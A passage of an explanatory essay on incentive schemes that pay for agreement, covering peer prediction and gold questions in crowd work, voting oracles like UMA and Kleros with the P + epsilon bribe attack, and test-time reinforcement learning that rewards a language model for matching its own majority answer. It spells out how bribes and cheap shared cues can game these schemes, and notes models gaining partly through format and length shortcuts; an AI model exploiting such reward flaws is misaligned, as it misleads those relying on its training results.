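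The researchers tested this in a simulation based on real labels of chemical compounds, with 50 workers, 500 tasks and a bonus for scores above a threshold. Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. But the simulated workers didn't collude. If the software adjusts only the answers of the worker it is scoring, workers in the skewed example who all answer "yes" every time match on 82 percent of photos, the same rate as honest workers.

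### When a cheap feature pays better than the work

All of these payments reward two workers whose answers vary from task to task in the same way, regardless of what makes them vary. *Informed Truthfulness* gives the examples of students who judge an essay's length instead of its quality, and workers who label a photo by the colour of its top-left pixel. Workers who use the same language model can also give answers that vary together.

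Suppose workers in the skewed example say "yes" to bright photos and "no" to dark ones. If half of the photos are bright and everyone judges brightness correctly, two workers' answers always match on the same photo and match half the time on different photos. These workers score 0.5, compared with 0.115 for honest workers. Any feature that picks out between about 6 and 94 percent of the photos would pay better than honest work, provided that workers identify it without mistakes.

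These workers are reporting a different, clearer signal than the one the requester wants, so the proof that garbling a signal can't raise mutual information doesn't rule this out. *Informed Truthfulness* shows that workers have no reason to switch signals under correlated agreement if the intended signal can earn them more than any alternative. That condition is hardest to meet for difficult questions and rare answers, where honest workers agree only a little more often than they would by chance.

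A worker who answers by brightness when no one else does earns nothing if brightness is unrelated to the correct answer, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Once about 19 percent of workers use brightness, it pays more than honest work at any scale, and workers who learn from their pay would gradually switch to it. Strangers may find it hard to settle on an irrelevant feature because they have no cue for whether "bright" should mean "yes" or "no".

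They don't need such luck when the feature is related to the question. In the earlier example, a rule that flags comments containing a swear word is right 75 percent of the time, and workers who read the comments are right 80 percent of the time. If abusive and harmless comments are equally common, and each method is equally accurate on both kinds, a worker who reads scores 0.18 against an honest peer, and a worker who only looks for swear words scores 0.15. The pay for the extra 0.03 has to cover the effort of reading. If that effort is worth 2 cents, the scheme must pay 67 cents per point, compared with 11 cents if guessing were the only alternative. If all the workers use the rule, they each score 0.5.

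The problem remains when workers are compared with themselves instead of their peers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) compares a worker's answers to a repeated task with the same worker's answers to new ones. This can avoid penalising an expert whose peers know less. But people may remember their first answers, and someone who always reports brightness is perfectly consistent. *Informed Truthfulness* notes that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proposed checking a random share of answers against ground truth in response to this weakness.

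## Mixing in questions with known answers

Workers who judge photos by brightness match each other, but they don't reliably match the correct answers. A requester who knows some of those answers can make it more profitable to look at the photo, whatever the other workers do. The requester can prepare questions with known answers beforehand (gold questions) or have an expert check a random sample of answers afterwards (spot checking).

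### How much checking is enough

Suppose the requester checks each answer with probability x, and workers don't know which ones it will check. A checked answer earns a reward R if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while an unchecked answer earns a flat fee. A worker who looks at the photo is right with probability q, and one who doesn't is right with probability g. The flat fee is the same for both, so looking is worthwhile when

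x × R × (q − g) ≥ c,

where c is the cost of looking. In other words, the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward a worker can expect from working, has to cover the effort.

Take the photos for which "yes" and "no" are equally common, with 90 percent accuracy and 2 cents' worth of effort. If a correct checked answer earns 20 cents, a check is worth 20 × 0.4 = 8 cents more to a worker who looks than to one who guesses. The requester then has to check a quarter of the answers, the same share as in Amazon's batch of 20 photos with 5 gold questions. A larger reward reduces the checking:

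| Reward for a correct checked answer | Share of answers to check |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 100% |
| 20 cents | 25% |
| 50 cents | 10% |
| $2 | 2.5% |

In every row, a careful worker earns an average of 4.5 cents per photo from the checks, so rarer checks don't raise the wage bill. But they make pay depend more on luck. With the $2 reward, a careful worker has an 8 percent chance of labelling 100 photos without a single check.

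With enough known-answer questions mixed in, looking at each item pays better than guessing, no matter what other workers do, even if nobody else looks. This isn't true when pay depends only on agreement with other workers.

But as with agreement pay, no reward is large enough if "yes" is right for 90 percent of the photos, because q − g is then zero. A requester can avoid this by using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" photos as gold questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) lists an even spread of answers as a requirement for a good gold set.

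A requester who uses random spot checks can check some answers more often than others. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) study students who grade each other's work. A teaching assistant checks some of the grades, but also makes mistakes. Students earn a reward only if the assistant checks a grade they gave and agrees with it.

In the rare-defect example, suppose the checker is 80 percent accurate, like the inspectors. An honest inspector matches the checker 68 percent of the time and one who always says "no defect" matches 74 percent of the time, so no single checking rate for all reports works. But with a 50-cent reward, the requester can make honest inspection worth 2 cents of effort by checking about 91 percent of "defect" reports and 32 percent of "no defect" reports. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that varying the rate this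 way also reduces the assistant's total work.

### Breaking up a shared prejudice

Della Penna and Reid, who gave the example of the misleading foreign word, explain why some known answers are needed. In their model, software compares workers' answers to try to identify the informed workers. Without known answers, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reports the shared prejudice.

Gold answers remove this equilibrium because workers who repeat the prejudice get those questions wrong. The software can then use the workers it has identified as reliable to judge others who did some of the same tasks, and use those workers to judge still others. This works only if workers' tasks overlap. A requester who knows which false translation is tempting can also look for workers who give it. Della Penna and Reid conclude that a small amount of gold data is enough, but they don't calculate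 how much.

In 2019, Goel and Faltings designed a payment scheme based on a similar idea. As Zarkoob and colleagues describe it, gold questions motivate a small group of workers, whose answers to other tasks are then used to check everyone else. This lets the same gold set cover more workers, but it assumes that each worker follows the same strategy on every task.

### Whether to pay for agreement on the rest

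A requester who checks a quarter of the answers still has to decide how to pay for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that paying for agreement on those answers can require the requester to check more answers than paying a flat fee would, even though paying for agreement uses information that a flat fee ignores.

In the balanced photos example, let a correct checked answer earn 20 cents and an unchecked answer earn 10 cents if it matches a peer's. If all the other workers answer by brightness, which takes no effort and is unrelated to the correct answer, a worker who does the same always gets the 10 cents on unchecked photos, while one who looks gets it half the time. Looking takes 2 cents' worth of effort per photo and, on unchecked photos, also loses the worker an average of 5 cents in bonus. The requester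 would have to check 54 percent of the answers before a worker gains by being the only one to look.

The requester could settle for making sure that workers earn more, after accounting for effort, if they all look than if they all go by brightness. That requires checking 39 percent of answers, whereas 25 percent was enough with flat pay. The figures are the same if the requester pays for unchecked answers with a cross-task score worth 10 cents a point, because brightness varies from photo to photo, so going by it earns a high score.

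Gao and colleagues prove a general version. If workers would earn more by all reporting the low-effort signal than by reporting honestly, even when looking takes no effort and nobody checks any answers, then making honesty the best-paid equilibrium requires at least as much checking with peer prediction as with flat pay. They find that this condition holds for every peer-prediction payment they know of that doesn't require knowing in advance how the signals are distributed.

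They also prove that without checks against known answers, no such payment can guarantee that workers do best by being honest. A signal that takes little effort to get might follow exactly the same statistical pattern as the one that takes more. Workers would then earn the same for reporting either, and the easier one saves them effort.

The argument depends on workers having a signal in common. In the 2016 model, every worker sees exactly the same signal without effort. A later summary of the work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), acknowledges that students in a large class may not all settle on one superficial feature of an essay, but suggests that they could still reach similar grades by combining several, such as length, spelling and vocabulary.

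The comparison also sets a high standard for peer prediction by requiring honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If the requester only needs honesty to be one of several equilibria, the ranking reverses. In the example, when the other workers are honest, the 10-cent bonus makes looking worth 3.2 cents without any checks. Gao and colleagues would reply that workers may not choose that equilibrium, and the candy game supports this.

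### What a peer's answer is worth in checks

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures a scoring method by the share of answers a requester would have to check against ground truth to motivate workers equally well. A value of 1 means the method is as good as checking every answer, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random.

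The estimates come from simulations of 50 workers, each paid according to how many others they outscored. The workers' accuracy was taken from a real Mechanical Turk data set. When workers made 60 percent of full effort, plain agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60 percent of the answers, while correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking half. All the peer-based scores were worth much less when effort was low, because a careless peer's answer is mostly noise.

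The simulated workers always report what they see, and when they don't try, their answers are random and independent, so they can't agree by using an easy cue such as brightness. The simulation therefore shows how well agreement measures effort among people who aren't gaming it. This is why plain agreement can rank near the top even though it is the easiest payment method to exploit.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the conflict with the earlier result. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up payments task by task instead of ranking workers, they fix the size of the reward, and they assume that all workers share a signal they can get with little effort. In the photo example, the size of the reward can't explain why flat pay needs less checking than the agreement bonus. Raising the reward from 20 to 50 cents reduces the checking needed to 10 percent with flat pay and 17 percent with the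 agreement bonus.

An easy signal that careless workers can coordinate on matters much more, and Xu and colleagues accept that many real tasks have one. For instance, people who label chatbot answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative far more easily than whether it is true. A requester who suspects such a signal has good reason to prefer known-answer checks with flat pay. Where careless workers have no signal to coordinate on, agreement scores can replace many of those checks.

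### When paying for quality improves it

Checking answers, however often, doesn't help if workers can't do better by trying harder. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers a base of 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found, so the bonus depended on peers even though the researchers had their own list.

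Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those offered none. Workers who were given the extra dollar without having to earn it improved by the same amount, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with 97 cents for those who had to earn it. One possible explanation is that workers already expected the requester to reject poor work. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

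A second task asked workers to say whether pairs of images were identical. A one-dollar bonus for getting 80 percent right improved accuracy more than paying everyone an extra dollar. The same bonus had no clear effect on transcribing handwriting or accented speech, although the researchers checked both against known answers. Workers without a bonus already got 95 percent of the handwritten words right. They got only 75 percent right with the recordings, and the researchers suspect that ability limited their accuracy.

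Ho and colleagues noticed that people who spent longer on the proofreading and the image pairs did better, while time made no clear difference to the transcriptions. They suggest running a small pilot with flat pay to check whether people who spend longer do better before offering a bonus. The evidence comes from only four tasks, and slower workers may differ in other ways, but a small pilot costs little. The bonus also has to be large enough to notice, since 5 cents had little effect on the proofreading. This may partly explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen saw so little improvement from a 3-cent bonus for correct answers.

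### Double or nothing

A guesser still gets about half of the yes-or-no gold questions right, and so collects about half of the rewards. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule that leaves guessers much less. Workers can skip a question by choosing "I'm not sure", and the requester sets a threshold T for how confident they should be before they answer. The worker's potential pay is divided by T for each correct gold answer, stays the same for each gold question skipped, and falls to zero if any gold answer is wrong.

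With a threshold T of one half, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct gold answer. For a worker who is right with probability r, answering multiplies expected pay by r / T and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering raises expected pay exactly when r is above T. On a yes-or-no question, a worker's best guess has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, so the requester needs a higher threshold to make skipping attractive.

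Someone who guesses on every yes-or-no question earns an average of 10 cents under this scheme, compared with 40 cents if each correct gold answer earned a third of the maximum. With ten gold questions, the guesser's average under the scheme falls to less than a tenth of a cent. Shah and Zhou prove that the scheme is the only payment rule that makes workers answer exactly when their confidence exceeds the threshold and also pays nothing to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong.

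The scheme also penalizes careful workers for occasional mistakes. A worker who is 90 percent accurate averages 58 cents with three gold questions. With ten, the average falls to 28 cents, and the worker earns nothing about two times out of three. The gold answers must again be balanced.

Five tests on Mechanical Turk used tasks such as recognising dog breeds and flags. In most cases, the majority answer had a lower error rate under the new scheme, often by half or more, at no extra cost. Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary. The comparison group had neither the new payment nor the option to skip questions, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the new payment.

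### Gold questions that workers recognise

Gold sets are usually small because they are expensive. Checco and colleagues show that workers who share what they have seen can often recognise the gold questions. The payment then gives them no reason to be careful on any others.

In an experiment, workers who knew which questions were probably gold spent more time on them but didn't neglect the others, and overall quality rose. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about workers who want to finish as fast as possible. A requester can prevent workers from recognising gold questions by choosing which answers to check only after they come in, but must then pay an expert for every new check.

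### Questions without a correct answer

Companies that train chatbots pay people to say which of two answers they prefer, and careful people can disagree. If 60 percent of careful people prefer one answer, two of them chosen at random will agree only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people tossing coins. If a worker values the effort of reading the answers at 2 cents, the requester would have to check every label against an expert's and pay a dollar for each match to make reading worthwhile.

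Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels even an ideal inspector would need to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference data sets, the inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 per annotator. If experts had to supply that many known answers to check someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well have the experts do the labelling. The researchers propose giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether the answers match, but a worker who used a consistent shortcut would pass, as in other checks that compare workers with themselves.

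Another approach uses only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees as the questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, select these pairs with a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences. On most of the six data sets they examined, the model matched the human label more than 90 percent of the time for the 10 percent of pairs it was most certain about. These pairs also look like ordinary work, unlike the common attention check that tells people to select the first option.

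In a test with 90 annotators on Prolific, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than such attention checks did. But an annotator can get the obvious pairs right and still guess on the close ones, where the company most needs a human opinion. And since a model chose the questions, an annotator who pastes in answers from a similar model would probably pass.

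## Bribing voters who are paid to match the majority

Gold questions require someone everyone trusts to know the answers. Some blockchain systems try to do without such a person. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and programs that run on it can hold money and pay it out automatically. These programs can't observe the outside world, so if two people use one to bet on an election, someone has to supply the result. A service that supplies such facts is called an oracle. Some oracles let anonymous people vote on the facts, pay those who match the majority and fine the rest. Blockchain courts settle contract disputes in the same way. Millions of dollars can depend on one answer, so outsiders may have a reason to bribe the voters.

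### SchellingCoin

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed an oracle of this kind for the Ethereum blockchain. Its first task would be to report the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Each participant submits a hash, a code that commits them to a number without revealing it. They then reveal their numbers, and the software rewards everyone whose number falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

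The name refers to Schelling's focal points. Buterin expected the truth to be the strongest focal point, and compared the scheme to questioning suspects in separate rooms. The suspects can easily match each other's stories by telling the truth, but will struggle to settle on the same lie.

Buterin also noted that anyone with more than half of the votes could set the result, and that someone with 49 percent could announce a false value and expect others to follow for fear of missing the reward. In theory, even a participant with 1 percent could succeed by promising a tiny bonus to everyone who reported the same false value. Buterin called this absurd in practice because it would be so hard to get everyone to abandon the truth at once.

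### From a question to a payout

UMA is an oracle that settles disputes for Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade "Yes" and "No" shares in future events. A winning share pays about a dollar and a losing one pays nothing. A question goes through these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, usually $750.
2. If nobody objects within a set period, from two hours to two days, the answer stands. An objector has to put up an equal bond.
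3. A first objection can reset the question, so that somebody proposes an answer again. A later one can send it to a vote among people who have staked UMA's own tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit.
4. Voters have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, and an answer needs 65 percent to win.
5. The software takes tokens from those who voted for a losing answer or didn't vote, and gives them to those who voted for the winning one. Polymarket's traders can then collect their money.

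Few questions reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1 percent. Most of UMA's votes are routine corrections. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

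UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which documents the current voting system, describes the fines as a cost of being wrong. But the software can only compare votes with each other, so it treats a voter as wrong if they are on the losing side. This is the majority rule with a penalty, except that people with more tokens have more votes.

*Kleros Long Paper* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes a court that works on the same principle. In an example from Kleros, a software developer in Nairobi stakes 2,000 of the court's tokens for a chance to judge disputes between freelancers and their clients. A larger stake would give him a better chance of a place on a jury. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros*, jurors have to predict the other jurors' decisions and vote accordingly. Kleros calls this arbitration, but Oxford Law Blogs (2026) questions whether the rulings legally count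 as arbitral awards.

### A bribe that costs nothing

In January 2015, Andrew Miller thought of a bribe that avoids the difficulty of getting everyone to switch votes at once. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains it with a yes-or-no vote in which everyone in the majority earns P and everyone else earns nothing. Suppose the true answer is "no". An outsider who wants "yes" to win promises P + ε, where ε is any small amount, to everyone who votes "yes" and ends up in the minority, so the outsider pays nothing if "yes" wins.

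| What most others vote | Pay for voting "no" | Pay for voting "yes", without the bribe | Pay for voting "yes", with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | P | 0 | P + ε |
| "Yes" | 0 | P | P |

With the bribe, voting "yes" earns ε more than voting "no" if most others vote "no", and P more if most others vote "yes". A voter who cares only about pay therefore votes "yes" without guessing what the others will do. Everyone else reasons the same way, so "yes" wins and the briber keeps the money.

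The bribe in the 2014 post rewarded people for joining the false side, but they still lost the oracle's own reward if too few others joined. Miller's version covers that loss, so people can accept the bribe even if they are certain that the attack will fail.

With 1,001 voters, a reward of $10 and an ε of $1, at most 500 voters can be in the minority. The briber must be able to pay 500 × $11 = $5,500, but keeps all of it if the attack succeeds.

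For the attack to work, voters must believe the promise, so the briber might put the money in a program that pays out automatically. The briber, or that program, must be able to see how each person voted. Voters must also care only about what this vote pays them, not about the truth or the future value of their tokens.

Each voter must also think their own vote is unlikely to decide the result. In the comments on DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), a link post on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that voting falsely was always the better choice. It is not if 501 people vote "no" and 500 vote "yes", because a "no" voter who switches makes "yes" win and still earns $10. Nobody gains by switching, so the true answer, "no", wins and the briber has to pay the full $5,500.

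Voters would earn more as a group if they could arrange this split. Buterin considers having each voter vote truthfully with 60 percent probability, but a single vote would then rarely decide the result, so each voter would earn more by always voting falsely.

Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory. At the time, its miners earned 25 bitcoins for extending the winning version of the ledger, so an attacker could promise 25.01 to those who backed a losing version. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and Buterin suggests that enough people may act unselfishly to make attackers unsure of success. Voting oracles might work in practice for the same reason.

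### What the defences cost

Deposits force the briber to promise a larger bribe. If voters in the minority also lose a deposit of $1,000, the briber has to promise each of them $1,011 and be able to pay $505,500 in total. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a version in which voters in the minority lose more of the deposit the closer the vote is. The briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, so deposits only stop bribers who can't make such a large promise believable. They also tie up the voters' money, and an honest voter who misjudges a close case can lose as much as a corrupt one.

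Kleros lets the losing side appeal to a larger jury. According to Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0*, each new jury has twice as many members as the last, plus one, so a jury of 3 is followed by juries of 7, 15 and 31. Jurors try to match the decision of a later jury whose members may not have been chosen yet, which makes it harder for a briber to reach everyone who matters. But the full series has 56 jury places instead of 3, and somebody has to pay for the extra work. Buterin found a further problem with letting later rounds decide who earns the rewards in earlier ones. If the briber convinces people that some distant round will be corrupt, jurors in every round before it have a reason to vote the way the briber wants.

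*How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* (Morgan, 2025) reports UMA's argument that nobody can verify a bribe, because voters can't see each other's votes while voting is open. However, UMA's own guide for voters says that the votes become public in the second 24 hours. A P + ε bribe is due only after the result, so the briber can look up the votes before paying. Hiding the votes for a day stops voters from copying a running total, but they can still announce their votes in a chatroom. Even if the votes were never published, people might be able to work them out if they could see which accounts had received rewards and which had paid fines.

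After a bitter dispute, the system can also split its token into two versions, one for each answer, and people decide which version to keep using. A briber who wins the vote may be left with tokens that nobody wants. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* discusses how this could work for courts like Kleros, where reviewing a case takes effort and honest jurors sometimes reach a different answer from the one an honest majority would choose. A split is a drastic remedy for a small dispute, such as one over a freelancer's website, because every user has to choose a version, including those not involved in the dispute.

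Liu and colleagues instead propose a second stage with trusted reviewers. Anyone who puts up a bond can ask for a review, and voters lose their stakes if the reviewers find that the answer they supported is incorrect. In simulations based on past markets, rewards of about $120 per market attracted enough voters in 99 percent of the markets the system could accept, if each voter took about five minutes to check the facts. The review stage is similar to spot checking in crowd work, and it relies on a trusted person, which these systems were meant to avoid.

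### Large token holders

Polymarket traders have complained mainly about the power of large token holders and about unclear questions. None of the complaints described here involves a known P + ε bribe.

In March 2025, people on Polymarket traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a mineral deal by the end of the month. There was no agreement, but UMA's voters decided on "Yes". *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that one of the five largest stakers, an account called BornTooLate.eth with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted "Yes". Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that Polymarket also defended the voting process.

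It is unclear whether this was an attempt to make money. The tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the owner had been buying them for over a year. The biggest winner in the market earned about $55,000. If the owner was that winner, a 3 percent fall in the token price would have cancelled the gain.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, defends the system with a similar argument. He told DL News in June 2025 that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders want honest results because manipulation would make their tokens worthless. But each holder bears only part of that loss, and someone with a large bet may gain more than they lose. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, successful attacks could also lower the price of the tokens, making the next attack cheaper.

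The survey found that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to decide any question if they voted together. If a large holder openly backs a false answer, people outside any such group may also vote for it to avoid a fine.

A large holder can profit without bribing anyone. Once the outcome of an event is clear, shares in the wrong answer might cost 2 cents each. Somebody who buys a million for $20,000 and then controls the vote collects about $1 million. Liu and colleagues compared the money still at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with what voters had staked at the time. In 24 markets, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, although an attacker would rarely capture the whole amount. UMA wouldn't fine the attacker, because the attacker's votes would be the majority.

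### Arguments about wording

Most of the larger recent disputes were about what a question meant. One market asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in an outfit that many news reports called a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports a total trading volume of $242 million, more than 57 percent of it in the six days after the market should have closed. The answer first proposed was "Yes", but UMA's vote overturned it and the final answer on 8 July was "No", according to Particle.news' *Polymarket Confirms ‘No’ Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats*.

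In December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on Polymarket's own American launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). They had to decide whether opening the site to a few testers made it "live", and they disagreed.

The software company Strategy caused another dispute when it sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026. Traders on Polymarket had bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May. The company disclosed the sale only on 1 June, and some token holders argued that this was too late to count, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. The final answer was "No", backed by 98.6 percent of the voting power, according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two traders then sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices,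 as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

The 98.6 percent result is a share of tokens, and the system fines voters who disagree with the majority. A voter who believed that the sale counted, but had seen others arguing for "No", would have expected to lose tokens by voting "Yes". The vote therefore can't measure how many people thought "No" was the better reading of the rules.

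The largest of these disputes concerned a peace deal with Iran. In June 2026, traders with $345 million in the market were arguing over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the market's terms required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Disputes were still arising in December, when a market on wallets linked to Bitcoin's unknown inventor went to a final review after two proposed "Yes" answers were challenged (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

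Fines can't solve this problem, because an unclear question may not have a single correct answer. Liu and colleagues recommend clearer wording, named sources and timely clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by the creators of Polymarket's questions, most of them made before anyone had proposed an answer. But a clarification helps only if voters follow it, and voters in the Ukrainian mineral market didn't.

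### Why few people would bribe a crowd worker

Small bonuses would make crowd workers cheap to bribe. If five workers label a photo and each can earn a 4-cent bonus for matching the majority, an outsider could promise 5 cents to anyone who gives the false answer and ends up in the minority. At most two workers could claim the bribe, so the outsider would risk only 10 cents.

Hardly anyone profits from a wrong label on a holiday photo, and this is the main protection against bribery. A briber would also have to find the workers, a few strangers among thousands, and would usually have to rely on screenshots to check their answers. A public blockchain makes it easier to find the workers and to check what they answered. But some crowd work affects outsiders. If reviewers decide whether to suspend an account or report a suspicious payment, the person under review has a reason to pay them for the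 wrong answer.

The arguments about wording are closer to everyday crowd work. For example, a worker may not know whether a toy gun counts as a weapon, and the instructions may not cover it. Paying for agreement then rewards workers for guessing how the others will read the question. If they all guess alike, the requester never learns that the instructions were unclear.

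## Language models rewarded for matching their own majority answer

Developers who train language models also run out of answers they can check. Models are usually trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Software rewards the answers that match known solutions. Without known solutions, developers can apply the same majority rule to a single model's answers. They have the model answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct and reward every answer that matches it.

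In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. Software extracts the final answers, finds the most common one, and gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. The software then uses 32 of the solutions to update the model.

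### One round of training

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 50 percent of the time, the right answer 40 percent, and other wrong answers 10 percent. In a group of ten samples with these proportions, the five with the common wrong answer receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0.

Many developers use a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares each sample with the rest of its group. *SelectTTRL* (2026) gives the formula, which is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

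Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the reward of sample i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The update makes samples with a positive A more likely and samples with a negative A less likely. Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the common wrong answer and −1 for everything else. Training pushes down the four right answers exactly as hard as the stray wrong one. With a known solution, A would have been +1.22 for the right answers and −0.82 for all the others.

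He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where such an update leads. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the current model, and β denotes its strength. If the majority answer has probability p and training continues until it has fully adjusted to that one vote, the new probability is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

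A real update covers only part of this distance. The table sets β so that e^(1/β) = 2, so each full round doubles the leading answer's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

| Full rounds of training | Leading answer | Second answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

Accuracy falls from 40 percent to 9 percent if the leading answer is wrong and the second is right, but rises from 50 percent to 89 percent if the leading answer is right. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100 percent.

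In this example, the right answer still wins by luck in about 38 percent of votes among 8 samples, 20 percent among 64, and fewer than 0.1 percent among 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates error due to chance from error due to the model preferring the wrong answer. More samples reduce only the first kind. Without outside information, a strong majority looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong.

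### What the training gained

The method can still raise accuracy if the model's most common answer is right often enough. Zuo and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
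|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The scores are now dated, but the gains are still strikingly large for training without any known answers. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test's correct answers. Training on one test also improved results on the others.

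Training raised accuracy above that of the starting model's own majority vote. On the AMC problems, a smaller model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority answers before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to repeating the vote during training, because the majority answers become more accurate as the model improves. Learning can also carry over between questions. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved its scores on AIME and AMC problems.

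Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's solutions shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624, while accuracy rose from 26 to 71 percent. Zuo and colleagues cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens, so before training the model may have failed on some problems because it reached the limit before finishing.

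Zuo and colleagues also explain why wrong majority answers did less damage than one might expect. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92 percent figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose 17 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right one, and the other 73 each give a different wrong answer. The vote rewards only the 17. It scores the other 73 wrong samples correctly by giving them no reward, but the only answer it reinforces is wrong.

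Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and found that training mostly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve. They classified only 0.7 percent of problems as newly learned and 21.6 percent as degraded. The weakest model got worse on 54 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but gains on other problems raised its average score from 43.9 to 52.1. The strongest model got worse on fewer than 1 percent.

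### The collapse into one answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger collections of problems, with 32 samples per problem, and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding the correct one. With the majority reward, accuracy peaked at roughly double the starting model's.

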